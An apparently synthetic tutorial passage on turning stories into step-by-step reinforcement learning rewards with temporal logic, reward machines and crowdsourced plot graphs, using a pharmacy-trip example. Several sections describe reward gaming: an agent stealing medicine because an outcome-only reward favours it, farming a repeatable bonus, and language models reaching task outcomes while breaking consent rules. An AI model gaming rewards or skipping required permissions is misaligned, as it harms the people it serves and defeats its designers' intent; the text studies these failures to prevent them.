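# Turning story events into step-by-step rewards with temporal logic and reward machines

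## Why a story's events do not fit an agent's steps

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game, a simulated house or a robot's workplace, and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Over many attempts, it learns to favour the actions that bring more reward. Somebody has to write the rule that produces the rewards, which is hard to do well for tasks that stretch over time. Most people find it easier to tell a short story about somebody doing the task the right way.

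One way to turn such a story into rewards is to use formal logic. Linear temporal logic is a notation for claims about order in time, such as "she bought the medicine before she went home". A reward machine is a small automaton that tracks the agent's progress through a task and gives rewards along the way. Researchers need such tools because a storyteller mentions four or five events, while the agent takes dozens or thousands of small steps and needs a reward at each one. The right reward for a step may also depend on something that happened long before it.

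### States, actions and rewards

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. At time t the agent is in a state xₜ, which holds everything the model records about that moment. The agent picks an action aₜ, the environment moves to a new state xₜ₊₁ with probability T(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, aₜ), and the agent receives the reward R(xₜ, aₜ, xₜ₊₁). A primitive step is one action and the change of state that follows it. An episode is one attempt at the task, from the starting state to the end.

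A policy π(a | x) gives the probability of each action in each state. Learning means searching for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is a discounted sum of rewards:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the reward for the first step, R₂ for the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. With γ = 0.95, each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 5%, which gives the agent an incentive to reach rewards sooner.

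The word "Markov" stands for an assumption: the current state and action settle the odds of what comes next and the reward for it, and the route by which the agent got there makes no difference. Common learning algorithms rely on this. Q-learning, for instance, keeps an estimate Q(x, a) of the return that the agent can expect after taking action a in state x. After every step it moves the estimate by a fraction α, the learning rate, towards a fresh target:

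Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + α [ R(x, a, x′) + γ maxₐ′ Q(x′, a′) − Q(x, a) ]

The simplest form of the algorithm stores these estimates in a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, so the table has no separate entry for "state x, reached after paying".

### A trip to the pharmacy

Take a very short story:

> Nora got a prescription at the clinic and took money out of the bank. She bought the medicine at the pharmacy and then went home.

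The story contains four story events, which are things a narrative reports as happening. To carry them out, an agent needs a world to act in. A cut-down version of Pharmacy World is suitable. Harrison and Riedl (2016) built the original, a grid of squares, in *Towards Learning From Stories* to train agents from stories, and later used it for their system Quixote. The cut-down version is a single street of ten squares, numbered 0 to 9, with the house at square 0, the clinic at 3, the bank at 5 and the pharmacy at 9. The state records the agent's square, whether it is indoors, and whether it carries a prescription, money or medicine, which gives 112 possible states. The agent can walk left or right, enter or leave a building, ask for an examination (which fails one time in four), withdraw money, buy the medicine, or take it without paying. Buying requires the prescription and the money and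 uses up both.

The link between story and street is a set of propositions, which are named yes-or-no facts about the agent's situation or its latest step. Five are enough:

- p: the agent obtains the prescription
- m: the agent withdraws money
- b: the agent buys the medicine
- r: the agent enters the house
- s: the agent takes the medicine without paying

A labelling function L(x, a, x′) maps each primitive step to the set of propositions true of it. The sequence of these sets over an episode is the label trace. In the following episode, the agent does what Nora did.

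| Steps | What the agent does | Story event | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | leaves the house | | ∅ |
| 2–4 | walks right to square 3 | | ∅ at each step |
| 5 | enters the clinic | | ∅ |
| 6 | asks for an examination, which fails | | ∅ |
| 7 | asks again and gets a prescription | "got a prescription" | {p} |
| 8 | leaves the clinic | | ∅ |
| 9–10 | walks right to square 5 | | ∅ at each step |
| 11 | enters the bank | | ∅ |
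| 12 | withdraws money | "took some money out" | {m} |
| 13 | leaves the bank | | ∅ |
| 14–17 | walks right to square 9 | | ∅ at each step |
| 18 | enters the pharmacy | | ∅ |
| 19 | buys the medicine | "bought the medicine" | {b} |
| 20 | leaves the pharmacy | | ∅ |
| 21–29 | walks left to square 0 | | ∅ at each step |
| 30 | enters the house | "went home" | {r} |

Of the thirty sets in this label trace, 26 are empty. The agent performs the same action at steps 6 and 7, but only step 7 is labelled p, so the label has to depend on the outcome. The state after the step is not always enough to determine the label. An agent that buys the medicine and an agent that arrives with no money and takes it both end up in the pharmacy with the medicine and nothing else. To tell b from s, the labelling function has to look at the action or at what the agent was carrying before the step. *LTL and Beyond*,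 by Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, lets the label depend on the previous state and the action as well as the new state, which makes it easier to name events that consist of a change.

In robotics the gaps between events are much wider. *PAIR* (Pyo, Kim et al., 2026) recorded people steering a simulated household robot through tasks with smart appliances. A demonstration of a whole task lasted 130.5 seconds on average and consisted of 9.9 subtasks, or about one every 13 seconds. *Behavior-Skill* (Ma, Luo et al., 2026) cut 10,000 demonstrations of household tasks into 235,492 pieces averaging 16.6 seconds, each a single skill such as placing a bag in a microwave. At a modest ten motor commands a second, a piece of average length would take 166 primitive steps. These pieces are also finer than the events of a story. A story about doing the dishes, for example, would leave out driving up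 to the dishwasher.

Harrison and Riedl think that gaps are inherent in stories, because people who tell stories skip steps and do not know the particulars of the agent's environment. A complete list of steps would not help much either, because it would fix one route through one street. Reinforcement learning is attractive because the agent learns how to walk the route itself. It needs the story to provide a reward that guides it from one event to the next.

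### The same last step, honest or not

The simplest reward depends only on the result of the story. Suppose the agent gets 10 for entering the house with the medicine, which ends the episode, and nothing for any other step. An agent that steals the medicine can then earn the 10 in 23 steps: leave the house, walk nine squares, enter the pharmacy, take the medicine, leave, walk nine squares back, and enter the house. The label trace has {s} at step 12, {r} at step 23, and the empty set at every other step.

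In the last step of both episodes, the agent starts outside on square 0 carrying only the medicine, enters, and is then indoors carrying only the medicine. The honest agent left its money and prescription with the pharmacist, and the thief never had either. The state before, the action and the state after are therefore identical, so no function R(x, a, x′) can give the two steps different values. Discounting then favors the theft, which returns 10 × 0.95²² ≈ 3.24 with γ = 0.95, while the purchase returns 10 × 0.95²⁹ ≈ 2.26. Harrison and Riedl make the same point about the full Pharmacy World, where an agent rewarded only for getting the drugs would be inclined to steal because stealing takes the fewest actions.

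Checks on the final result have the same weakness outside toy environments. In *BABA-Bench*, Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney (2026) had 14 language models act for patients in 47 simulated cases, for example by ordering a walker and finding the insurer that pays for it. The models reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke a procedural rule in 254 of those 921 (28%). *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls this pattern "corrupt success". In 164 of the 254 runs, the models lacked a permission they needed, such as the patient's consent to share records. Sending the records is the same action with or without consent, and whether it is right depends on an earlier event. Vasudevan and colleagues were grading finished models, so their figures show how many bad runs an outcome-only check would pass, but not what training on such a check would do.

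Penalising the theft needs no memory, because the labelling function detects it when it happens at step 12. A penalty of 5 at that step cuts the thief's return to about 0.39, less than the return from buying the medicine. But penalties only cover the wrong actions that the designer has thought of, and they leave out how the task should go, which is what the story is about. Rewarding every good event is worse, because an agent that earns a bonus each time r is true can collect it forever by stepping out of its house and back in. *Learning from Stories*, by Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl, warns about such repeatable events, including entering and leaving buildings, and its agent tracks its place in the story for this reason. The agent should get the bonus only once, at the right moment, and which moment is right depends on what has already happened.

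### Paying for histories

A reward is non-Markovian if it depends on earlier events as well as the current state, action and next state. The idea of building a decision process around such rewards goes back to *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996). Its example is a robot that should be rewarded for delivering coffee only if somebody asked for coffee beforehand. The decision process has the same states, actions and transition probabilities as a Markov decision process, but its reward function takes the whole history ⟨x₀, …, xₙ⟩ as input.

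Nobody can write out a reward for every history, since there are infinitely many. Bacchus and colleagues therefore attach rewards to logical formulas about the past. If φ₁, φ₂ and so on are the formulas and ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on the amounts that go with them, then

R(⟨x₀, …, xₙ⟩) = the sum of all ρᵢ whose formula φᵢ is true of ⟨x₀, …, xₙ⟩

For the pharmacy example, one formula would be enough. It would give the agent a reward of 10 when the agent has just entered the house with the medicine, having bought it at some earlier step.

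This reward is fair, but it has left the Markov assumption behind, and with it Q-learning and most other standard methods. The repair is to add memory to the state. Give the agent one extra bit, *paid*, which starts at 0 and switches to 1 at the first step where b is true. The 112 states become 224. The honest agent now reaches its door with *paid* = 1 and the thief with *paid* = 0, so the two last steps are no longer the same triple, and a perfectly ordinary reward function can pay 10 for one and 0 for the other. The purchase still returns 2.26 and the theft returns nothing. (An agent that steals the medicine and goes back later to pay would also collect. A designer who minds can add a second bit that records s.)

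The policy also needs the extra memory bit as input, because the best action can depend on it even when the state of the street is the same. An agent standing outside the pharmacy with only the medicine should walk home if it has paid. If it has not, walking home earns no reward, and it would do better to set off for the clinic and the bank.

*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) makes the same repair for a coffee robot by adding a variable for "order received and not yet served", and notes that some such addition is always possible except in pathological cases. Storing the whole history is impractical, because a record of a single yes-or-no fact at each of thirty steps can already take 2³⁰ values, about a billion. The reward often needs far less. Bacchus and colleagues point out that "G has been true at some time" takes one bit, however long the episode. But a reward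 for "P was true exactly n steps ago" forces the agent to remember the last n values of P, which makes 2ⁿ combinations. Stories seldom require this kind of memory, because their rewards depend on which events have happened so far and in what order.

Finding the right bits by hand takes some cleverness once a task has more than one or two conditions. Bacchus and colleagues' main result is an algorithm that finds them automatically. It labels each state with formulas that summarise the relevant part of the past, which produces an ordinary Markov decision process. They prove that an optimal policy for this larger process gives an optimal policy for the original one.

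### From text to reward

Later work keeps this plan but replaces the labelled states of Bacchus and colleagues with an automaton. A person or a language model first picks out the events in the text and the order that the story imposes on them. A formula of temporal logic then states that order exactly. Camacho and colleagues show how to turn formulas from several such logics into finite automata, and how to add rewards to an automaton to make it a reward machine. The machine's current state serves the same purpose as *paid* above. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes the machine as keeping just enough memory to make the reward Markovian again. At each primitive step, the labelling function detects which propositions are true, the machine changes state or stays where it is, and its output is the reward for that step. *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) automates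 most of this process but skips the formula. A language model writes the reward machine directly from a description of the task, and a second model, which can interpret images, supplies the labels. Because the second model sometimes mislabels an image, the agent works with a probability for each state the machine might be in.

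## From story text to events and their order

Nora's story is easy to turn into propositions because each clause describes one event and the clauses follow the order of events. Other people's stories are messier. Two storytellers describe the same visit to the bank in different words, a third mentions the weather, and a fourth starts with Nora at home and works backwards. A person or program has to turn these texts into one list of events and one set of constraints on their order.

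*Story Generation with Crowdsourced Plot Graphs* (Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that extracts events and their order by comparing many short stories about one situation, such as a bank robbery or a date at the cinema. It produces a plot graph, which contains events, arrows showing which events come before others, and links between events that never occur in the same story. The team wanted plot graphs for generating new stories, and Harrison and Riedl later used one to define the rewards in Pharmacy World. The method is older than today's language models, but each step can be inspected to see where errors enter.

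### Merging sentences into events

Published stories are poor raw material because they leave out what readers already know. Riedl (2016) points out in *Computational Narrative Intelligence* that a news report of a bank robbery gives the details that made the robbery unusual and omits what all robberies have in common. His group therefore paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to write stories describing a typical case. Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues (2012) list the rules for the writers in *Crowdsourcing Narrative Intelligence*: one activity and one verb per sentence, no conditionals or compound sentences, and proper names from a supplied cast, so that the program doesn't have to work out whom a pronoun refers to. A situation with 40 to 50 events takes roughly 60 to 80 stories, which cost between 60 cents and a dollar each.

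If one person writes "Nora withdrew cash" and another writes "Nora took money from the bank", both sentences should count as the same event. To detect such matches, the program splits each sentence into grammatical relations, such as "cash is the object of withdrew". It compares objects only with objects and subjects only with subjects, and scores each pair by how close the words are in WordNet, a database that organises English words by meaning. It then pairs up the relations of the two sentences so that the total score is as high as possible.

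Wording alone can mislead. At a cinema people wait in line for tickets and then wait in line for popcorn, and the two sentences may be identical. Li and colleagues therefore add a second score for position, measured as the percentage of the way through the story:

similarity = grammatical similarity + λ × similarity of position

The weight λ is small, between 0.15 and 0.3 in later versions, so position mainly separates sentences that look alike.

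The last step uses a clustering algorithm called OPTICS to find groups of sentences that lie close together by this measure. Each dense group becomes an event, and the program discards sentences that belong to no group, such as remarks about the weather. This assumes that people mention important events more often than unimportant ones, which is reasonable for a typical trip to the pharmacy but risky for anything rare. With a minimum group size of four, which the team used for its bank robbery stories, the program drops an event that only three storytellers mention, even if it is a safety check that the others took for granted.

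The usual score for such groups is purity. It takes the largest set of sentences in each group that describe the same event, adds up the sizes of these sets, and divides by the total number of sentences. Li, Lee-Urban and Riedl (2012), in *Toward Autonomous Crowd-Powered Creation of Interactive Narratives*, report a purity of 80.4% for the bank robbery. Their system, Scheherazade, did less well on some other subjects. A later collection has 69 stories about buying medicine at a pharmacy, averaging 12.6 sentences each. A person who sorted the sentences by hand found 58 events and judged 17% of the sentences irrelevant. The program's groups had a purity of 70.5%. Of the links it made between sentences, 78% were right, but it found only 51% of the links it should have made, which means it often split one event into several or discarded relevant sentences.

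Such errors carry over to the next stage, learning the order of events. If the storytellers' descriptions of visiting the bank are split evenly between two groups, each group has only half the evidence about which events come before or after the visit. Li and colleagues corrected the groups and named the events by hand before learning the order of events in the bank robbery. Their results on order therefore assume that the events have already been identified correctly.

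### The order of telling and the order of happening

Here is Nora's trip again, told differently:

> Nora came home with her medicine. She had bought it at the pharmacy after taking money out of the bank. Before that, she had been to the clinic for a prescription.

The pharmacy example tells its events in the order r, b, m, p, but they happened in the order p, m, b, r. A program that ordered events by their position in the text would get all six pairs backwards. The grammar gives clues to the actual order. "Had bought" places the purchase before the homecoming, and "after" places the withdrawal before the purchase. "Before that" is less clear. It may mean before the bank or only before the pharmacy, and in the second case we can't tell whether the prescription or the withdrawal came first.

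Literary theorists distinguish the fabula, which is the events in the order they happened, from the sjuzhet, which is the events as told. Riedl warns that flashbacks, jumps forward and passages with no clear place in time may confuse a program that learns from stories. Scheherazade mostly avoids the problem because the people who write its stories have to give a complete sequence of events, and the program treats sentence order as event order. A designer who starts from ordinary prose has to work out the order of events first.

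*KnowMe-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models understand a person from a record of that person's life, reorders flashbacks using a stack, a list where the last item added is the first one removed. The program adds a level to the stack when the narrator enters a flashback and removes it when the narrator returns. It can then move the events told inside the flashback to an earlier place. The procedure also separates a memory from what triggered it. In "at the counter, Nora remembered withdrawing the money", the remembering stays at the counter and the withdrawal moves back. A stack alone does not determine how two separate flashbacks relate to each other. Human literary experts check the finished records.

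Some events overlap in time, as in "Nora held up an umbrella while she walked home." In Scheherazade's stories, one of the two events has to be written first, and if different writers choose different orders, the plot graph will allow either order. This is wrong because an agent that walks home and then holds up an umbrella has not done what Nora did. One remedy is to split the lasting event into its start and end, so that Nora opens the umbrella before she sets off and closes it after she arrives.

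A language model can read all these clues directly, but not reliably. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on how pairs of events in narrative passages relate in time. It used Allen's interval algebra, which distinguishes thirteen relations between two stretches of time, including "before", "overlaps" and "during". The table gives the share of correct answers for pairs where one event came before the other.

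| Model | Told in the order of happening | Told in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 54.3% | 41.5% |
| Gemini | 45.0% | 21.4% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 43.6% | 28.2% |
| Qwen | 25.7% | 17.5% |

These scores are low even for events told in order. For three of the models, about three quarters of the wrong answers on reversed pairs followed the order of telling; for Qwen, the share was 47%. It is unclear whether the models read stories as if they had no flashbacks, because two analyses gave different results. After controlling for the number of sentences between the events and for which relation was correct, the study found no significant effect of reversal for any model. The other analysis, which controlled only for distance and allowed interactions between the clues, found a significant effect for three of the four models.

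Part of the difficulty comes from how the question is asked. The models received the events as a list, and Gemini's accuracy collapsed whenever the list order contradicted the order in which the events happened, regardless of the order in which the passage told them. The strongest models had the most difficulty with flashbacks where both the list and the passage put the later event first. Anyone who uses a language model to order events can shuffle the list and ask again, since an answer that changes with the list is not evidence about the story.

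A program can also get most pairs of events right and still rarely put a whole story in the correct order. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman, 2025) tested models on putting lists of known facts in chronological order. As the lists grew longer, the orderings stayed roughly right, but the share of lists with every item in its place fell sharply. Simple arithmetic helps explain why. A story of twelve events has 66 pairs, and a program that got each pair right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would get all 66 right in only about 3% of stories. With medium or high reasoning effort, GPT-5 ordered lists of every length without a mistake, but it already knew those facts from its training, so it did not have to work out their order from a narrator's tenses.

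Video is even harder. *NEST* (2026) tested seven models on long videos and scored them by F1, which combines the share of reported relations that are correct with the share of true relations that the model finds. On relations that involve flashbacks, five of the seven models scored zero, and the best scored 28.6%. These were openly available vision models, some from 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the leading systems of late 2026.

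### Which orders are constraints

Once the events are sorted by when they happened, a single story gives a total order, in which every event comes before or after every other. Nora's four events make six pairs, and the story fixes the order of all six, but it doesn't show which of those orderings were necessary. Nora needed the money before she could buy the medicine, whereas she could have visited the clinic and the bank in either order.

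Comparing many stories helps, because pairs that do not matter should come out both ways. The result is a partial order, which keeps some of the "this before that" constraints and leaves other pairs free. Scheherazade finds it by counting. For two events A and B, let n be the number of stories that mention both and k the number that put A first. The 2012 version draws an arrow from A to B if k/n exceeds a threshold, which Li and colleagues set at 0.6 for the bank robbery. A later version uses a one-sided binomial test. It asks how likely it is that a fair coin, tossed n times, would come up heads fewer than k times:

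confidence(A before B) = Σ C(n, i) / 2ⁿ, summed over i from 0 to k − 1

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i stories out of n. One minus the confidence is the p-value, the chance of a split at least this lopsided if storytellers had no preference. A single story gives a confidence of exactly one half for every pair, so it provides no evidence. Five stories that all agree give a p-value of 1/32, or about 0.03.

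Suppose that 40 people write about Nora's trip and all of them mention the four events. The counts below are invented.

| Order | Stories | p-value | Constraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| prescription before money | 25 of 40 | 0.08 | weak evidence |
| prescription before purchase | 38 of 40 | below 10⁻⁸ | yes |
| money before purchase | 39 of 40 | below 10⁻⁹ | yes |
| purchase before going home | 40 of 40 | below 10⁻¹¹ | yes |

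The other two pairs don't need arrows because the existing arrows already imply their order. For example, if the money comes before the purchase and the purchase before going home, then the money comes before going home. Without the weak constraint, two orders are acceptable: p, m, b, r and m, p, b, r. The one story in which the purchase comes before the money most likely contains a flashback, despite the instructions, or a sentence placed in the wrong group.

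Scheherazade, however, would have kept the weak constraint. It holds in 25 of 40 stories, or 62.5%, which clears the threshold of 0.6. Its confidence is 0.92, and the later version typically requires only about 0.7, which 23 of 40 stories would satisfy. This is sensible for generating stories, because an unnecessary constraint only makes them less varied. In training an agent, the same constraint would turn a habit of storytellers into a rule, and an agent that went to the bank first would lose reward for a harmless choice.

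A stricter threshold does not fully solve this, because the test measures whether storytellers prefer one order, while the designer wants to know whether the other order would be wrong. With 400 stories and the same 62.5% split, the p-value for "prescription before money" falls below one in a million, even though 150 people have told an acceptable story in which Nora gets the money first. The exceptions matter more than the p-value for judging whether an order is necessary. Fifteen acceptable exceptions in 40 stories are strong evidence against a rule, while one odd story may be an error.

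An order can appear in every story without being required. If the character always visits the clinic before the bank, because a story about medicine naturally starts with illness, the counts will look just like those for getting money before buying. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowledge from outside the stories. In the street of ten squares, the rules of the environment make it impossible to buy without money, but they don't require visiting the clinic before the bank. If the rules are unknown, the designer can ask the storytellers whether the other order would also have been acceptable.

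A threshold can miss constraints in parts of a story that few people mention, so Li and colleagues let the program add an arrow that falls slightly short of the threshold. The program can do this if the arrow brings the distances between events in the graph closer to their average distances in the stories. The arrows can also form a loop, with A before B, B before C and C before A, when the evidence for each pair comes from different stories. No sequence of events could satisfy such a graph. The later version prevents loops by giving every event a level and accepting an arrow only if it leads from a lower level to a higher one. Among the sets of arrows that meet this condition, it picks the one with the largest total of log(confidence) − log(threshold), which favours keeping many arrows and gives priority to those with better support.

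### Alternatives and optional events

People also carry out the same task in different ways. Suppose a friend drives Nora into town in 15 of the 40 stories, she takes the bus home in 20, both happen in three, and neither happens in two. The lift and the bus seem to be alternatives, since a friend who drives her there will usually drive her back.

Li and colleagues detect alternatives with mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether one event occurs tells us about whether the other does. For each of the four combinations, with a and b equal to 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not, the program computes

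C(a, b) = p(a, b) × log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

and adds the four results. High mutual information is not enough, because two events that always occur together have it as well. The program therefore also requires C(1, 0) + C(0, 1) to be above zero, which means that the presence of one event goes with the absence of the other. For the lift and the bus, the mutual information is about 0.31 with natural logarithms and the extra sum about 0.48. The team's threshold for the bank robbery was 0.05, so the program would link the two events as mutually exclusive.

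In all three stories with both events, the lift comes first, which is enough for an arrow from the lift to the bus home. Scheherazade treats arrows as causal, so an event can only happen once everything before it has happened. Nora therefore cannot take the bus home before the lift, and the exclusion rules it out afterwards, so she can never take it. Scheherazade fixes this by marking both events as optional, which lets Nora skip the lift and take the bus. It does not do so if another event already makes the bus home possible. For example, suppose some stories had Nora take the bus into town, and this event excluded the lift and came before the bus home. Choosing it would remove the lift from the graph, so she could then take the bus home.

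A graph with arrows, exclusions and optional events can allow far more sequences of events than the stories it was built from. The bank robbery graph came from 60 stories and has 31 events, and Li and colleagues counted at least 149,148 different sequences that it allows. They also found mistakes in it. One exclusion stops the teller from handing over a bag once the robber has demanded money, although both can happen in the same robbery. They expected players of their interactive story not to notice the missing choice, but a reward based on this graph would exclude a valid way of carrying out the task.

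Harrison and Riedl avoided such mistakes by drawing their plot graph by hand. In it, the agent can seek a prescription at a hospital or a doctor's office and buy strong or weak drugs. The graph generates 213 stories, which they arranged as a tree to track the agent's progress. Their success in Pharmacy World supports using plot graphs for rewards, but it does not show whether a graph learned from people's stories would have been good enough.

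### How often people agree with a learned graph

*Story Generation with Crowdsourced Plot Graphs* (2013) evaluated its graphs by the stories generated from them, and found those stories comparable in quality to simple stories by untrained people. This only loosely tests whether the graphs order events correctly, since readers may forgive an unusual sequence, and a story can still read well when the graph's ordering rules are stricter than necessary.

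A later test of Scheherazade checked the arrows in its graph for a date at the cinema, which was built from sentences that a person had sorted into groups. The test used 30 pairs of events joined by an arrow and 29 pairs that the graph left unordered. The researchers showed each of 144 people a few pairs and asked which event was more likely to come first, with "unable to tell" as a third answer. The two versions of the method compared here are the one that uses a threshold plus repairs and the one that assigns levels.

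| Agreement with the graph | Threshold and repairs | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 53% | 57% |
| Pairs joined by an arrow | 70% | 70% |
| Unordered pairs | 28% | 34% |
| Pairs on which everyone gave the same answer | 76% | 88% |

Guessing among three answers would give 33%. The figures in the high seventies and eighties are much higher than the overall ones but cover only 29% of the pairs. The arrows match people's judgments well, and whenever people were unanimous about a pair joined by an arrow, they agreed with it. For unordered pairs, the match is no better than chance, so the method may be missing constraints that most people assume.

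The wording of the question makes that hard to judge. People who think buying popcorn usually comes before finding a seat will answer "popcorn first", even if they would accept either order. Their answer counts against a graph that leaves the two events unordered, although that may be the right choice for a reward.

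## Writing the order as temporal logic formulas

The forty stories about Nora left three constraints: the prescription and the money each come before the purchase, and the purchase comes before going home. These constraints are still ambiguous in English. "The purchase comes before going home" doesn't specify whether Nora has to go home at all, or whether she may stop at home before buying anything. A temporal logic formula settles such questions because it is either true or false of any label trace.

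### The operators of LTLf

Computer scientists first used linear temporal logic (LTL) to specify concurrent programs, and its formulas describe infinite traces. An episode of reinforcement learning comes to an end, so it needs the finite-trace version, LTLf. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, give the standard definition. A formula φ has one of five forms:

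φ ::= a | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | ○φ | φ₁ U φ₂

Here a is any proposition, ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", ○ means "next" and U means "until". Take a label trace of n steps, numbered from 1 as in the pharmacy table. The following rules determine whether a formula is true at step i:

- a is true if the label of step i contains a.
- ¬φ is true if φ is not.
- φ₁ ∧ φ₂ is true if both parts are.
- ○φ is true if there is a step i + 1 and φ is true there.
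- φ₁ U φ₂ is true if φ₂ is true at some step j, no earlier than i and no later than n, and φ₁ is true at every step from i up to j − 1.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 1. "Eventually φ", written ◇φ, is short for true U φ, and "always φ", written □φ, is short for ¬◇¬φ. The formula φ₁ → φ₂ means "if φ₁, then φ₂".

In Nora's thirty-step episode, p is true at step 7, m at 12, b at 19 and r at 30. This gives the following results.

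| Formula | Meaning | Where it is true |
|---|---|---|
| ○p | the agent gets the prescription at the next step | step 6 |
| ◇b | the agent buys the medicine now or later | steps 1 to 19 |
| □¬s | the agent does not steal from now on | every step |
| ¬b U p | the agent does not buy until it gets the prescription | steps 1 to 7 |

The operator ○ means exactly one primitive step later, but "next" in a story can mean many steps later. If "Nora got a prescription and next took out some money" is translated as ◇(p ∧ ○m), no agent can satisfy the formula, because the agent has to leave the clinic, walk two squares and enter the bank between the two events. The operators eventually and until suit stories better because they allow any number of steps between events.

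The end of a finite trace also changes what some formulas mean. At step 30 there is no next step, so ○φ is false whatever φ is. Therefore ¬○s is true there and ○¬s is false, although the two always agree on infinite traces. On an infinite trace, □◇r requires the agent to go home again and again forever, but on a finite trace it only requires r to hold at the last step, because "eventually" at the last step can only refer to that step. De Giacomo and Vardi show that ◇□r has the same meaning on finite traces. Some papers, such as *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020), also allow a trace with no steps. On this empty trace ◇r is false and □¬s is true, which fits an agent that has not moved yet and so has neither achieved anything nor broken a prohibition.

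LTLf cannot express every rule that a finite automaton can. For example, a two-state automaton can check whether a trace has an even number of steps, but no LTLf formula can require this. Stories rarely impose such rules. A program can compile any LTLf formula into a finite automaton, so automata can express every rule that LTLf can.

### Reusable patterns

Most constraints in a story fit one of a few patterns. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) lists nine patterns for robots, drawing on two older collections. Four of the nine cover nearly everything in Nora's story.

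| Pattern | Formula | Meaning in the pharmacy example |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | ◇r | the agent goes home at some point |
| Prohibition | □¬s | the agent never takes the medicine without paying |
| Precedence | ¬b U p | the agent does not buy before it has the prescription |
| Response | □(b → ◇r) | after every purchase, the agent goes home |

A precedence formula written with U requires its second part to come true eventually. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026), a set of teaching slides, gives the example "not(cookie) until homework-done". A parent would not usually accuse a child of breaking this rule by skipping both the cookie and the homework, but that child violates the formula because the homework never gets done. The weak until, written W, drops this requirement, so φ₁ W φ₂ is also true if φ₁ stays true to the end. An agent that never gets a prescription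 and never buys anything satisfies ¬b W p but not ¬b U p.

The until operator also allows both events to happen at the same step, since ¬b only has to hold before the step where p is true. This makes no difference on the street of ten squares, where a step has at most one label. But a robot that reports its labels once a minute might produce {p, b}, and the formula would hold even if the purchase came first within that minute. Writing ¬b U (p ∧ ¬b) rules this out.

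Response is a weaker requirement than its name suggests. An agent that never buys anything satisfies □(b → ◇r), because b never occurs. One response can also count for several triggers, so an agent that buys medicine three times and then goes home once satisfies the formula too.

### A duty that arises from a violation

Some rules apply only after another rule has failed. Philosophers call them contrary-to-duty obligations. Suppose the designer adds an action that lets the agent pay for medicine it took earlier, and a proposition d that is true when it does so. The duty to pay afterwards is then a response pattern with the theft as its trigger:

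□(s → ◇d)

Joining this formula to the prohibition with "and" adds nothing. Whenever □¬s is true, there is no theft, so □(s → ◇d) is also true. The combined formula is therefore equivalent to □¬s alone, and a thief who pays later violates it just like one who never pays. Using the repair formula instead of the prohibition is too lenient, because taking an item and paying later then counts as fully acceptable. The designer has to keep the two formulas separate and attach an amount to each, as Bacchus and colleagues do with their formulas about the past. With a penalty of 5 for each formula that the episode violates, the results are as follows.

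| What the agent does | □¬s | □(s → ◇d) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| buys the medicine | true | true | 0 |
| steals it and pays later | false | true | 5 |
| steals it and never pays | false | false | 10 |

"Later" in LTLf means before the episode ends, so if the episode stops when the agent carries the medicine into the house, a thief who means to come back and pay tomorrow has no chance to do so. A single payment is also enough for any number of thefts. The formula □(s → ○(¬s U d)) instead requires a payment after each theft and before the next one.

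### The whole story as one formula

Nora's story, with the order of clinic and bank left free, becomes

(¬b U p) ∧ (¬b U m) ∧ (¬r U b) ∧ ◇r ∧ □¬s

In words, the agent does not buy the medicine before it has the prescription, does not buy it before it has the money, does not enter the house before it has bought the medicine, eventually enters the house, and never steals. The best way to check such a formula is to try it on short traces. The table lists only labeled steps, because adding empty steps does not change whether any of the five parts is true.

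| Trace | ¬b U p | ¬b U m | ¬r U b | ◇r | □¬s | Whole formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, m, b, r | true | true | true | true | true | **true** |
| m, p, b, r | true | true | true | true | true | **true** |
| s, r | false | false | false | true | false | **false** |
| p, m, b | true | true | true | false | true | **false** |
| r, p, m, b, r | true | true | false | true | true | **false** |

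The first two rows show that the agent can visit the clinic and the bank in either order. In the third row, the thief fails the first two parts even though it never bought anything, because U requires the agent to get the prescription and the money eventually. With W in place of U, the thief would pass those two parts, but the whole formula would still give the same result for every trace, because ◇r requires the agent to go home, ¬r W b requires a purchase before that, and a purchase requires the prescription and the money. The choice between U and W matters if the designer rewards each part separately, since an agent that stands still satisfies ¬b W p from the start.

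The trace p, m, b describes an agent that did everything right but ran out of time on the way home. It also describes the honest episode at step 19, with eleven steps left. The formula is false in both cases, although the second agent can still satisfy it. An automaton built from the formula distinguishes traces that don't yet satisfy it from those that no longer can, which makes the automaton more useful for rewarding individual steps.

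The first two parts of the formula are redundant on this street. The pharmacist will not sell without a prescription and money, so no agent can violate either part by buying too early. Keeping them lets the designer reuse the formula in a world with a careless pharmacist, where they would matter.

### Two meanings of "then"

The last trace in the table may seem harsh. The agent stepped out of the house, stepped back in, and afterwards did exactly what Nora did. It fails because ¬r U b forbids entering the house at any time before the purchase. Whether the story forbids that depends on how one reads "she bought it, then went home". It can mean that she went home at some point after buying the medicine:

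◇(b ∧ ◇r)

Or it can mean that she did not go home until she had bought it, and then did:

(¬r U b) ∧ ◇r

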